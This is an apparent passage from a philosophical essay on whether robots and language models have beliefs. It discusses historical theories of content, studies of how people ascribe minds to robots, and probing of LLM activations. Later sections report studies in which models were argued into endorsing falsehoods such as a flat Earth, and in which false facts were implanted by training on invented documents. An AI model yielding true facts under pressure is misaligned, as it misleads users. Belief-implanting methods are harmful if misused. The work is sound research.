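Ruth Millikan also held that what a state means depends on its history, but she gave evolution a larger part. For her, a thing's *proper function* is roughly whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why it is there. A heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump, because earlier hearts led to more hearts by pumping. Deliberate design and selection can also give things functions, as they did for the drinks machine. So on her account, even the hard-wired robot's memory entry can be *wrong* about where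 the pills are, though this alone wouldn't show that the robot has beliefs and desires.

Dennett asked Dretske why learning should matter so much, since natural selection is also a process of trial and error. If a connection can acquire a function because it worked during one animal's life, an inborn connection can acquire one because it worked for the animal's ancestors. This argument seems right, and it favours Millikan's view.

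Dennett also thought that history often leaves a state's function unclear. A frog will snap at a lead pellet thrown past it. Its visual signal is mistaken if it is supposed to mean "fly", but if it is supposed to mean "small dark moving thing", the signal is correct and the mistake comes later. Frogs with this signal survived because most small dark moving things near them were flies, which fits both descriptions. Dennett saw no further fact that could decide between them. A similar doubt arises about the learning robot, whose state might be for tracking pills or small white boxes.

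### A duplicate without a history

If the content of beliefs depends on history, an exact copy of a believer might believe nothing. In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. The replica would go to his house and seem to write philosophy, but Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned what any of its words meant.

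Suppose a similar accident produced a duplicate of the learning robot overnight, including the entry for the second drawer. At eight o'clock, the duplicate would go to that drawer just as the original would, even if somebody had moved the pills. But nothing in it would have acquired a function through learning, evolution or design, so on Dretske's account it would have no beliefs or desires.

A dispositionalist would say that the duplicate believes whatever the original believes, at least if both or neither are conscious. Fodor could probably agree, because he thought that a symbol's content depends on what would cause it rather than on what actually caused it. The nurse would also find it natural to say that the duplicate was wrong about the drawer.

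A defender of the historical view can reply that the same is true of functions in general. If a lump of tissue formed by chance and pumped blood, it would be useful, but it wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped. The duplicate might also acquire functions later. If the hospital kept it because it delivered pills reliably, it would be in the same position as the drinks machine in Panama. But it would be strange for a robot to believe nothing on Monday and all sorts of things by Friday when the only relevant change is the hospital's decision to keep it.

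The example doesn't refute the historical view, since our intuitions about such bizarre accidents may not be reliable. But it does show a drawback of the view. A robot's history can explain why a state is *supposed* to match the world, yet we need to know only what the robot is like now to predict what it will do next.

### Does training count as learning?

The pill robot with a trained network is a more realistic test. Its engineers chose what to reward during the simulated deliveries, so one might call any resulting functions theirs, but they didn't choose the internal states that steer the robot. Training strengthened the influence of some states because they carried information that made deliveries succeed, as Dretske requires.

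A dog trainer also decides what to reward, but the dog already wants the biscuit. The network's reward is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights. Dretske's view therefore gives a better reason to say that the trained robot has beliefs about the pills than to say that it wants to deliver them.

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the later period when it can be mistaken. He asked whether anything marks the end of the first period. For this robot, something more or less does, because the engineers fix the weights on a particular day. But it is hard to see why this should matter. Going to the wrong drawer in the last simulated delivery looks just as much like a mistake as going to the wrong drawer on the ward the next morning.

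Copying is a further problem for the view that a robot's reasons must come from its own learning. Once one network works well, the manufacturer can load its weights into a thousand new robots, none of which has learned anything itself. On this view, the new robots have no reasons for what they do, even if the original does. The nurse would have to know whether the robot in front of her was the original or a copy to tell whether it believed anything.

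Millikan's account handles this better. The manufacturer copied these weights because they had guided successful deliveries, so the copies can inherit their functions, much as a new heart inherits its function from earlier hearts. The accidental duplicate might have exactly the same weights, but on this account they don't inherit those functions, because nobody copied them for what they could do.

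## How do people describe robots, and does knowing how they work change it?

Searle expected people to stop crediting a robot with beliefs once they learned that it only ran a program. Psychologists can test whether this happens, but their experiments can only show when people ascribe beliefs and desires to robots, not whether robots have any. Even if every nurse in the hospital said that the pill robot thought the pills were in the second drawer, a representationalist would want to check the robot's memory before agreeing.

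*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) argued that researchers often confused four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what robots will do. People can ascribe a mental state to something without thinking it has a mind, as when they say that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks. Similarly, someone may explain a robot's behaviour by what it wants, then deny that it has a mind when a researcher asks directly. Most experiments have studied which mental states people ascribe to robots, and few have tested whether doing so helps people predict robots' behaviour.

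### The same kitchen, with a woman or a robot

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed Swedish university students eight captioned pictures of a character, Ellis, in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman in the pictures shown to 47 students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. The behaviours included mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated on a seven-point scale how intentional each behaviour was, how much control Ellis had over it and how desirable it was. They also rated the plausibility of seven kinds of cause, such as a conscious goal or a personality trait.

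Students gave intentionality an average rating of 4.14 when Ellis was a woman and 4.16 when Ellis was a robot. They thought the robot had slightly less control (4.08 against 4.61). Their ratings of the possible causes differed significantly in only about a fifth of the comparisons, mostly those about goals and personality. For all eight behaviours, they found personality a less plausible explanation when Ellis was a robot.

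Students rated the woman's good behaviour as more intentional than the robot's (5.40 against 5.00). The paper is inconsistent about whose bad behaviour they rated as more intentional, but its averages imply that it was the robot's (about 3.3 against 2.9). Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent than humans. People may also suspect, when a machine burns a cake, that somebody set it to do so.

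These results show that people can easily apply the same concepts to a robot as to a person, but not that they would have chosen those concepts themselves, because several captions already described Ellis as lying, happy or frustrated. In 2019, de Graaf and Malle avoided this problem by analysing how people explained robots' behaviour in their own words.

### Cheating at cards or losing its balance

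Another approach is to offer people a mechanical explanation as well as a mental one. In 2019, Serena Marchesi and her colleagues introduced a questionnaire that does this, the InStance Test, in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's cards while he is looking away. Participants move a slider between the explanation that iCub was trying to cheat and the explanation that it briefly lost its balance. Scores run from 0, for someone who always fully preferred the mechanical explanation, to 100, for someone who always fully preferred the mental one.

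In the first study, participants leaned towards the mechanical explanations but also chose many mental ones. In 2021, Marchesi and others used the test to compare iCub with a human. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2024) report that people tended to choose mental explanations for the human and mechanical ones for the robot. This qualifies the result from the kitchen, where the students had no mechanical explanation to choose. But people chose mental explanations for the robot just as quickly as mechanical ones, so neither seemed to need more thought.

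Fiala and colleagues found something similar in 2014. When people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified" the box's location, they preferred the non-mental term, "identified". So a nurse who says the pill robot "thought" the pills were in the drawer might be equally willing to say it had "recorded" them there.

How a robot moves also affects how people describe it. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to people and asked which they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. The intentional stance was more popular when the wheelchair reacted to things than when it repeated the same movements.

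### Roboticists, therapists and students

If understanding robots makes people less willing to ascribe beliefs to them, roboticists should score lower on the InStance Test than other people. Roselli, Navare and colleagues compared roboticists who had a doctorate or were working towards one with psychotherapists who had spent about as long in education. The 12 roboticists who finished the test averaged 36.7, and the 14 therapists averaged 51.9.

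This difference is statistically significant, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 28 points. The researchers simulated the comparison 10,000 times using the averages and spreads they had observed, and 66% of the simulations gave a significant result. So even if the true difference is as large as it appeared, about one in three studies of this size would not produce a significant result.

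The cause of the difference is also unclear. Nine of the 12 roboticists were men, while all the therapists were women, and the therapists were about six years older on average. Knowing about robots may have lowered the roboticists' scores, but the therapists' work may instead have raised theirs, because it involves constantly explaining behaviour by what people think and want.

The researchers also recorded the participants' brain activity while they rested before the test. The therapists showed stronger gamma activity, which other studies have linked to reasoning about minds, at five electrodes towards the back right of the head. The groups did not differ in beta activity, although an earlier study had found that it distinguished people who favoured mental explanations of robots from those who favoured mechanical ones. These recordings add little to the participants' answers, because nobody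 was judging a robot at the time.

The roboticists averaged 36.7, so people who build and program robots for a living did not reject the mental explanations outright. Some may have treated these explanations as convenient shorthand, as McCarthy thought an engineer could.

In *The role of prior exposure*, Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues gave 134 Italian high-school students half of the InStance Test, then a 45-minute lecture on how robots work and what they are for, and then the other half of the test. The lecture ended with two videos of iCub watching films with someone. In the first, iCub seemed to be acting by itself, but the second showed an experimenter controlling it from another room.

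The students' average score for willingness to see iCub as having a mind rose from about 35 to 42, although the researchers had expected it to fall. It rose both for students at an art school and for those at scientific and technical schools.

One explanation the researchers offer is that people come to like things they have seen more often, and so become readier to treat them as fellow agents. Another is that the students now imagined someone controlling iCub in the photographs too. A student who agreed that iCub was trying to cheat might then have meant that the *operator* was, much like the nurse who discovered an operator in the basement.

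Roselli and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing scenarios in which iCub was with a person to those in which it was alone. Scores rose in both, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a hidden operator could be controlling iCub whether or not a person is with it.

The lecture may not have caused the rise. Every student attended it, so there was no control group. The students also answered different questions before and after the lecture, and the later questions may have made mental explanations more attractive.

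Other experimenters have kept the robot the same and changed only what they told people about it. In a 2012 study that Datteri describes, Wiese and colleagues showed participants a robot's face that looked left or right while they identified something that appeared on one side of it. The robot's gaze influenced participants more when they had been told that a human was controlling the robot than when they thought an algorithm was. So people's beliefs about what controls a robot can affect how they respond to it. But the researchers assumed, without checking, that these instructions would change whether people ascribed mental states to the robot.

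None of these studies is a good test of Searle's prediction. Learning that a person is secretly controlling a robot is quite different from learning that a program is, and roboticists differ from therapists in many ways besides what they know. A better experiment would randomly divide nurses into two groups, show only one group how the pill robot's program chooses a drawer, and then ask both groups to explain the same trips.

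### One trip, three explanations

In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) present a system for studying how the wording of a robot's reports about itself affects people. They chose a simulated robot on wheels because people might see a mind in a humanoid one whatever it said. The robot runs errands in a bookshop or a small house, and a language model uses one of three styles to report what it is doing.

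For instance, a user tells the robot to go to the shelf of books on wellness. In the mentalistic style, the robot answers that it believes it knows where it is going. In the teleological style, which is about purposes, it says the goal of the movement is to reach the shelf. In the mechanistic style, it gives a series of numbers for its motors. The researchers propose to show people a video of the trip with one of these explanations or none, and compare what the viewers say about the robot's mind. They have published sample conversations but no results from participants.

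The experiment depends on the robot doing the same thing each time. In this system, the language model also helps choose the robot's actions, and the style of explanation is part of the model's input, so the style could affect what the robot does as well as how it describes its actions. Researchers can avoid this by adding different explanations to a single recording.

The explanations also differ in ways besides their use of words like "believe". In the mentalistic style, the robot talks about a "cozy spot" where it can rest, which many people would find friendlier and easier to follow than a list of motor commands. If people credited that robot with more of a mind, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was the mental words, the friendliness or the clarity.

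A mechanistic explanation also doesn't necessarily tell people how the robot works. In one of the sample conversations, the numbers the robot gives as its speed are really the coordinates of the bookshelf. Researchers can therefore use the system to test whether *sounding* like a machine makes a robot seem less like it has beliefs, but someone who read this explanation would learn nothing more about how the robot works.

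### What a choice of words leaves out

Datteri argues that someone who chooses a mental explanation on a questionnaire may only find it convenient. Others may think the robot has a mind but choose the mechanical explanation for fear that the experimenter will laugh at them. The InStance Test can't distinguish these cases.

In Datteri's view, a person ascribes a belief to a robot in the full sense when they believe that the robot has it, whether or not they say so. One nurse might say "it thinks the pills are in the drawer" as a figure of speech, while another might believe this literally and never say it. An experimenter who recorded only what the nurses said would wrongly conclude that the first ascribed the belief to the robot and the second did not.

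The mechanistic explanations can also imply mental states. In one scenario, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The test counts "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" as mentalistic and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" as mechanistic. But Datteri points out that to track a hand, a robot arguably needs an internal representation that changes as the hand moves. A roboticist who chose the mechanistic explanation could still think iCub had states that were about something. The roboticists' lower scores might therefore reflect a different view of *how* iCub's mind works, not a denial that it has one.

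Datteri mainly criticises the questionnaires for covering only half of the intentional stance. They measure whether people ascribe mental states to a robot, but not whether people also expect it to act rationally, and someone can do either without the other.

Suppose two nurses, Anna and Ben, agree that the pill robot wants to deliver the pills and believes they are in the second drawer. Anna assumes the robot will do whatever makes sense given that desire and belief. Ben assumes only that it follows a fixed rule: if it wants to deliver the pills and believes they are in a certain drawer, it drives to that drawer. On most mornings they will make the same prediction. But if a bed blocks the corridor, Anna will expect the robot to find another way round, while Ben can't use his rule to predict what it will do. They could get the same score on the InStance Test, although only Anna has adopted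 the intentional stance. Datteri suggests calling Ben's approach a "mentalistic design stance".

A pedestrian may accept that a self-driving car "wants" to avoid hurting anyone but still not trust it to act sensibly at a crossing.

People can also treat a robot as rational without ascribing beliefs to it. The psychologist John Anderson proposed predicting a system's behaviour by working out the best way for it to reach its goal, given its surroundings and the limits on its computing power. This requires no assumptions about what the system thinks. A hospital planner could use a map of the ward to predict the pill robot's route in this way.

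Researchers could test whether people expect a robot to be rational by adapting an experiment with infants. In 1995, Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a ball that took a curved path around an obstacle. They then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it took the new but more sensible straight one. A comparison group had seen the ball take the curved path with nothing in its way from the start. A version for adults could use a robot that drives around a bed, although taking the shortest route is only a small part of being rational.

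Thellman and Ziemke recommend another test from developmental psychology, the false-belief task on which Schwitzgebel modelled his robot. Experimenters could let people watch someone move the pills while the robot was away, and then ask where it would go. People who answered "the fourth drawer" would have overlooked the robot's absence. But people who correctly answered "the second drawer" might have reasoned either that the robot *believed* the pills were still there or that its memory still contained the number 2.

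### How children explain robots

Some people's explanations fit neither of these descriptions exactly. *Mentalistic stances towards robots* (Larghi and Datteri, 2024) draws on evidence from children who studied robots' behaviour and tried to explain it. They were taking part in a project inspired by Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist known for imagining very simple vehicles that seem to have feelings. Some of the children's explanations divided the robot into parts that process representations, much as a cognitive scientist might explain a person's behaviour.

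A child who thought about the pill robot in this way might say that the part that sees tells the memory where the pills are, and the memory then tells the wheels where to go. Larghi and Datteri call this a "folk cognitivist" explanation. It differs from the intentional stance, which ascribes beliefs and desires to the robot as a whole. They argue that it isn't simply the design stance either. The child's explanation mentions representations, which an explanation of what each part is for need not do.

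The children's explanations suggest that people can combine mental and mechanical descriptions of a robot, though they don't show how common this is. When people learn how a robot works, they may keep some of the mental language and apply it to the robot's parts. A nurse who used to say "it thinks the pills are in the second drawer" might start saying "its memory still has them in the second drawer". The InStance Test could count this as a move away from the intentional stance, but a representationalist would say that she had learned where the robot stores its beliefs.

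## Do language models have beliefs by either standard?

The engineers who built the planner could show a nurse the sentence that sends the robot to the second drawer. The developers of a language model, a program that answers questions and writes text, can't point to a similar sentence in the model, even though they wrote its code and can look up every number it uses.

### Knowing the code and knowing the weights

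A language model is a large neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers, and outputs a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, another program runs the network on a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Developers usually train it further, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer.

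The code for all this only specifies how to multiply and add the numbers, and contains nothing about Paris or pills. If developers used the same code to train two networks on different texts, one might answer that Paris is the capital of France and the other that Lyon is. Somebody who knew the code completely couldn't tell from it which network would give which answer.

"Knowing the program" can therefore mean knowing a language model's code and training procedure, or knowing what its learned states represent. As with the pill robot's trained network, developers can know the first without knowing the second. They can record every activation while the model runs, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they still have to work out what the activations represent.

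Searle expected us to stop crediting a robot with beliefs once we found the program that explained its behaviour. We have had the code for language models from the start, but it doesn't explain why a model gives one answer and not another. To find out whether the model believes something, a representationalist has to experiment on its activations. A dispositionalist needn't look inside it, but has to find out what it would say in an enormous range of conversations.

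### Stable answers and unstable ones

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet his conditions for belief\*, because their answers changed too easily. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes picked waffles over eggs, sometimes picked eggs, and sometimes refused to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron and gave the wrong atomic number for it. It then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

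He made an exception for common knowledge. The models consistently answered that Paris is the capital of France and drew sensible conclusions from it, which he thought was probably enough for belief\*. He saw no sharp line between such cases and those where the models were less consistent.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would hold on to common knowledge under pressure. They chose five facts: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people have landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. In conversations of 20 turns, they tried to talk each model out of each fact without offering any evidence against it. Sometimes they appealed to friendship and trust. At other times they got the model to concede that it only reproduces patterns from texts it can't check, then argued that it had no right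 to be sure of anything. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty.

All eight models from October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026 generally did better, and some resisted the appeals to friendship, but the researchers eventually found a way to sway them all. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 had held firm on all five facts through 65 turns. They then instructed it to be "friendly" and argued with it at length about the Moon landing. It eventually said that, if it had to give a probability that the landing happened, it would say 50%.

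Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts don't work as *core* beliefs for the models. People keep a core belief even when they can't answer an argument against it, because so much else depends on it. A nurse who can't refute a philosopher's proof that she might be dreaming will still hand out medication. The models defended the facts only until they ran out of replies. The researchers didn't test people in the same conversations, though, so we don't know how many would have given in just to end them.

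The results are less informative about ordinary belief\*. A model counted as giving way at a given turn if it did so in even one of five runs, so it had to stand by each fact through about 100 answers. Schwitzgebel asks only that a believer *rarely* deny what it believes, but he also expects a belief\* to stay the same unless new evidence comes in, and here there was none. What a model does after giving way matters too. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described how ships would recede without dipping below the horizon. If it had then given the usual answer when asked how long it takes to fly from Sydney to Santiago, it would have had some of the dispositions of each belief, like the robot that reports one drawer and goes to another.

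Models' predictions can also change without anyone pressing them. *From Drift to Coherence* describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question. At first its predictions drift, although it has learned nothing new about the question.

### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretationist would ask whether supposing that a model believes something helps us predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

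For each case, they asked for 16 responses. Three were about how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions came with instructions, such as to act if the probability was above a third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone who cared only about the average outcome would act in the same cases under all three instructions.

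Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all 16 responses to a case there was a single hidden number, *z*, which they interpreted as how strongly the model believed, say, that the patient had the disease. When the instructions set a threshold τ for acting, one version of their statistical model gives the chance that the language model acts as

logit Pr(act) = α + β(logit *z* − logit τ)

where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number α measures how ready the model is to act in general, and β how sharply it distinguishes cases above the threshold from those below. Suppose α is 0, β is 4 and the model believes to degree 25% that the patient is ill. If the threshold is 20%, it will order the test about 76% of the time. If the threshold is a third, it will do so only about 16% of the time.

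They estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much harder to predict. They also responded differently to equivalent instructions, and were often less likely to act when the decision was described as a bet. With the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the improvement on guessing that all the other responses gave.

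In Dennett's terms this is a real pattern, because one number captures most of the information in sixteen. It is good evidence that capable models meet the interpretationist's standard on questions of this kind. But the test is narrow. A hospital calculator that computed a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure and compared it with a threshold the doctor typed in could also pass the kidney test, and few people would say that it believed anything. The language models are more impressive because they did the same for party games and psychology experiments, though nobody had written a rule for each. Bennett would think this breadth important. As Smolin and Wilder accept, a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

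Their experiment also raises the question of who the believer is. The same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for several probabilities from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning the model continued. On some subjects, then, it may be more accurate to attribute a belief to the model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

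### How a probe works

To apply the internal standard, researchers have to find a state in the network that could be the belief. Their main tool is the probe, the small program that the engineer used on the pill robot's network. A probe for truth works like this:

1. Collect many statements that are known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain".
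2. Give each statement to the language model and record its activations at one layer. This produces a list of numbers, *h*, which may be thousands of entries long.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)) is close to 1 when the statement is true and close to 0 when it is false.
4. Try the probe on statements it has not met before.

Suppose there were only two activations, *w* was (1, −1) and *b* was 0. A statement that produced the activations (3, 1) would score 2, which the formula converts to a probability of about 88% that the statement is true. One that produced (1, 3) would score −2, which gives a probability of about 12%. If we plot each statement as a point with its activations as coordinates, training the probe means searching for a flat boundary with the true statements on one side and the false ones on the other.

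*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, with some extra processing. It classified 94% of new statements correctly. The information was easiest to read in the early and middle layers. In later layers, it either disappeared or took a form that a flat boundary couldn't separate.

Even a successful probe might only be detecting whether a sentence resembles what people often write, which would work well for statements about capital cities and badly for popular myths. Early probes did fail in this way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two well-known methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, for instance to statements containing "not". They also argued that there are conceptual reasons to expect such methods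 to fail even if language models have beliefs.

An unsuccessful probe proves even less. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two kinds of probe for predicting DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations. A linear probe was right 32% of the time. An attention probe, which can give different weights to activations from different points in the text, was right 88% of the time. Someone who had tried only the linear probe could have wrongly concluded that the activations held almost no information about the answer.

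A more powerful probe, however, might compute the answer itself instead of detecting information already in the model. To test this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels. It did no better than chance, which suggests that the successful probe was detecting information that was already there.

### Four requirements for a belief-like state

In response to such problems, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

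- **Accuracy.** On subjects the model could be expected to know about, the state should usually mark true statements as true and false ones as false.
- **Coherence.** If it marks "the pills are in the second drawer" as probable, it should mark the denial as improbable. It shouldn't rate "the pills are in the second drawer and the drawer is locked" as more probable than the first half alone.
- **Uniformity.** The model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects. If a probe that works for geography is useless for medicine, it has probably found something about geography.
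- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its answers.

The last requirement also came up with the pill robot's memory entry. Accuracy makes more sense as a rule for researchers than as a condition for having beliefs, since a person with many false beliefs still has beliefs. Unless a state tracked the truth to some degree, researchers couldn't tell whether it marked statements as true or as, say, surprising.

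By July 2026, the evidence looked better than it had in 2023. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested linear probes against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, the researchers *steered* the models, meaning they changed the activations along the direction the probe had found, and this reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. A single direction worked across subjects if the probe had been trained on varied examples.

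The steering result matters most because it is evidence that the state has effects, not just correlations. It still doesn't meet a representationalist's standard for belief, because pushing the activations towards "true" might make a model more inclined to answer "yes" without changing what it infers or plans. Researchers would have to check several different kinds of response, as with the pill robot's network.

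### Putting a false fact into a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to that sort of check by giving models beliefs they didn't have before. They used 24 false facts, ranging from a plausible recent event to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F.

They tried to implant each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: by stating it persuasively in the model's instructions, by making small, targeted changes to the weights, and by training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the fact was true. They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up cake temperatures when they were irrelevant.

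To test the model's behaviour, the researchers asked it about cakes and also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also told the model that somebody had trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue with it for four turns. Separately, they used probes to see whether its activations for the false fact resembled those for things it had learned in the usual way.

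The surgical changes failed almost every test. A model with the false fact in its instructions applied it widely, even when answering indirect questions, but often dropped it under challenge, and its activations were unlike those for genuine knowledge. The model trained on documents usually applied the false fact, defended it in debate, and had activations much like those for things it really knew. The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The model gave these up more easily, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

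The two standards therefore gave different results only when the behavioural tests were easy. Someone who had just watched the instructed model write recipes for 450°F might have concluded that it held the belief, although the probe suggested otherwise. Once the researchers challenged the model, its behaviour also suggested that it lacked the belief. A dispositionalist should hope for this result, since a few recipes are poor evidence of a broad pattern. However, Slocum and colleagues made agreement between the standards more likely by counting generality, robustness and internal resemblance together as the "depth" of a single thing.

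The model trained on the false law of gravity is harder to describe. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would probably say the model was in between believing and not believing the law. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say it had stored both laws and different questions activated different ones, as they might say of Geraldine and her son. Finding two separate states in the model, each with its own effects, would favour their description over his.

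The two standards can conflict more directly when a model seems to represent the truth internally but gives a wrong answer. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, a model that answers incorrectly may still have worked out the truth, because a probe can sometimes read it from the earlier layers. But a state that never affected any answer would fail the use requirement, so a representationalist shouldn't call it a belief either. The two standards lead to different conclusions only if the state guides other things the model does. Even then, a dispositionalist could reply that the model's dispositions include those other things, and that the wrong answer was the exception.

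Sokol and colleagues suggest probing a model when it gives way, and the conversations about the flat Earth would be a good place to try this. If the model's activations still marked "the Earth is flat" as false, that would suggest that it was only going along with the user. If they no longer did, the argument would seem to have changed more than what the model says.

### Which theories count language models as believers?

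Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that *language agents* have beliefs and desires on almost all the leading theories. These systems combine a language model with a program that records observations, goals and plans in ordinary English. In one experiment, 'Smallville', such agents lived in a simulated town. Each began with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and recorded its observations in a "memory stream". The program selected important memories and gave them to the language model, which wrote a plan for the day and revised it when something unexpected happened.

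Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the sentences in an agent's memory stream are the best candidates for its beliefs. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. The sentences in its memory stream gave it the right dispositions to speak, act and draw conclusions, which satisfies a dispositionalist who doesn't require consciousness. An interpretationist can hardly make sense of the agent's conversations without attributing beliefs and desires about the party to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that even if belief requires conscious experience, as Schwitzgebel holds, an agent without any would still be a borderline believer.

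Representationalism requires more. A language agent, like the planner, stores readable sentences that look like beliefs. But while the planner's code fixes what a sentence about drawer 2 will do, a sentence in a language agent has effects only through the language model, which may misread or ignore it. McDermott would also warn against assuming that a file works as the agent's memory because somebody has called it that. An engineer could test whether a stored sentence functions as a belief by changing it and checking whether the agent's plans and remarks change to match, just as with a network's activations.

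In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) separate whether a language model represents the world from whether it is disposed to act. They argue that it meets key conditions on representation from several rival theories, including causal theories like Fodor's and theories that appeal to a state's function, like Millikan's. Meeting these conditions would give the model's states content, but a state can have content without being a belief, as with the pharmacy manual in the pill robot's memory.

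David Chalmers has tried to let research go ahead without settling what belief is. In 2025 he called for *propositional interpretability*, explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes and how probable it takes something to be. One of its goals is a running log of those attitudes. A probe falls short of this because it can only check statements a researcher thinks of, while a log would have to include beliefs nobody had thought to look for.

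Chalmers also proposed a view he calls quasi-interpretivism. A system has a *quasi-belief* that the pills are in the second drawer if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. The view leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. The idea is close to belief\*, but it starts from Dennett's interpreter instead of a list of dispositions. People who disagree about whether language models have minds can use it to discuss what the models quasi-believe.

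Some critics think the prefix does harm because it suggests that a language model is a slightly lesser version of a person, when it may be reliable on one question and hopeless on another that any person would find just as easy. A comment on the essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that we can say a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm without expecting it to make long-term plans, because we know which implications of the word to ignore. We are still learning which implications to ignore for language models, so we can predict less from "it believes this" than we could about a person.

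Other sceptics argue that a bare language model has no beliefs because it produces likely continuations of text and never checks its words against the world. This objection is weaker for a model that can search the web or control a robot. The pill robot, for example, can check whether the drawer is empty by opening it.

Another sceptical idea is that a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this "bibliotechnism" and defend it up to a point. Even new sentences can get their meaning from the human texts behind them, much as a shopping list gets its meaning from the shopper. It is harder for this view to explain how a model can use a new name for something new. Suppose a nurse asks a model to name the ward's robot, and it suggests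 "Trundle" and goes on to talk about Trundle's deliveries. No earlier text used the name for this robot, so the model can't have borrowed the reference from one. We could say that the model intends the name to refer to the robot, but a library has no intentions. A defender of the library view might answer that the nurse supplies the reference when she accepts the name. That seems right if she reads the suggestion, but less so if the model only uses the name in its own notes.

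### What more evidence could settle

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) describes a talk about how language models make medical decisions. Soon after the talk began, an audience member objected to the word "beliefs", saying it isn't clear that language models have them as people do. The speaker replied that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent.

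Neither disputed what the models had done, so another thousand medical decisions wouldn't have ended the argument. Much of the disagreement about language models is likewise about the standard for belief, such as whether belief requires consciousness, whether a system that only produces text does enough to count as acting on a belief, and whether the right dispositions would suffice without the right internal states. People already disagreed about these questions when the only example was a robot with a drawer number in its memory.

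Other disagreements are about facts. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of Levinstein and Herrmann's work, calls the existence of beliefs in language models largely an empirical matter, which is true once someone has chosen a standard. Experiments can show how often a model abandons a well-known fact, whether people would do the same in that conversation, and whether the state that a probe finds guides the model's inferences as well as its answers. Several of these answers have changed within three years because both the models and the probes have improved.

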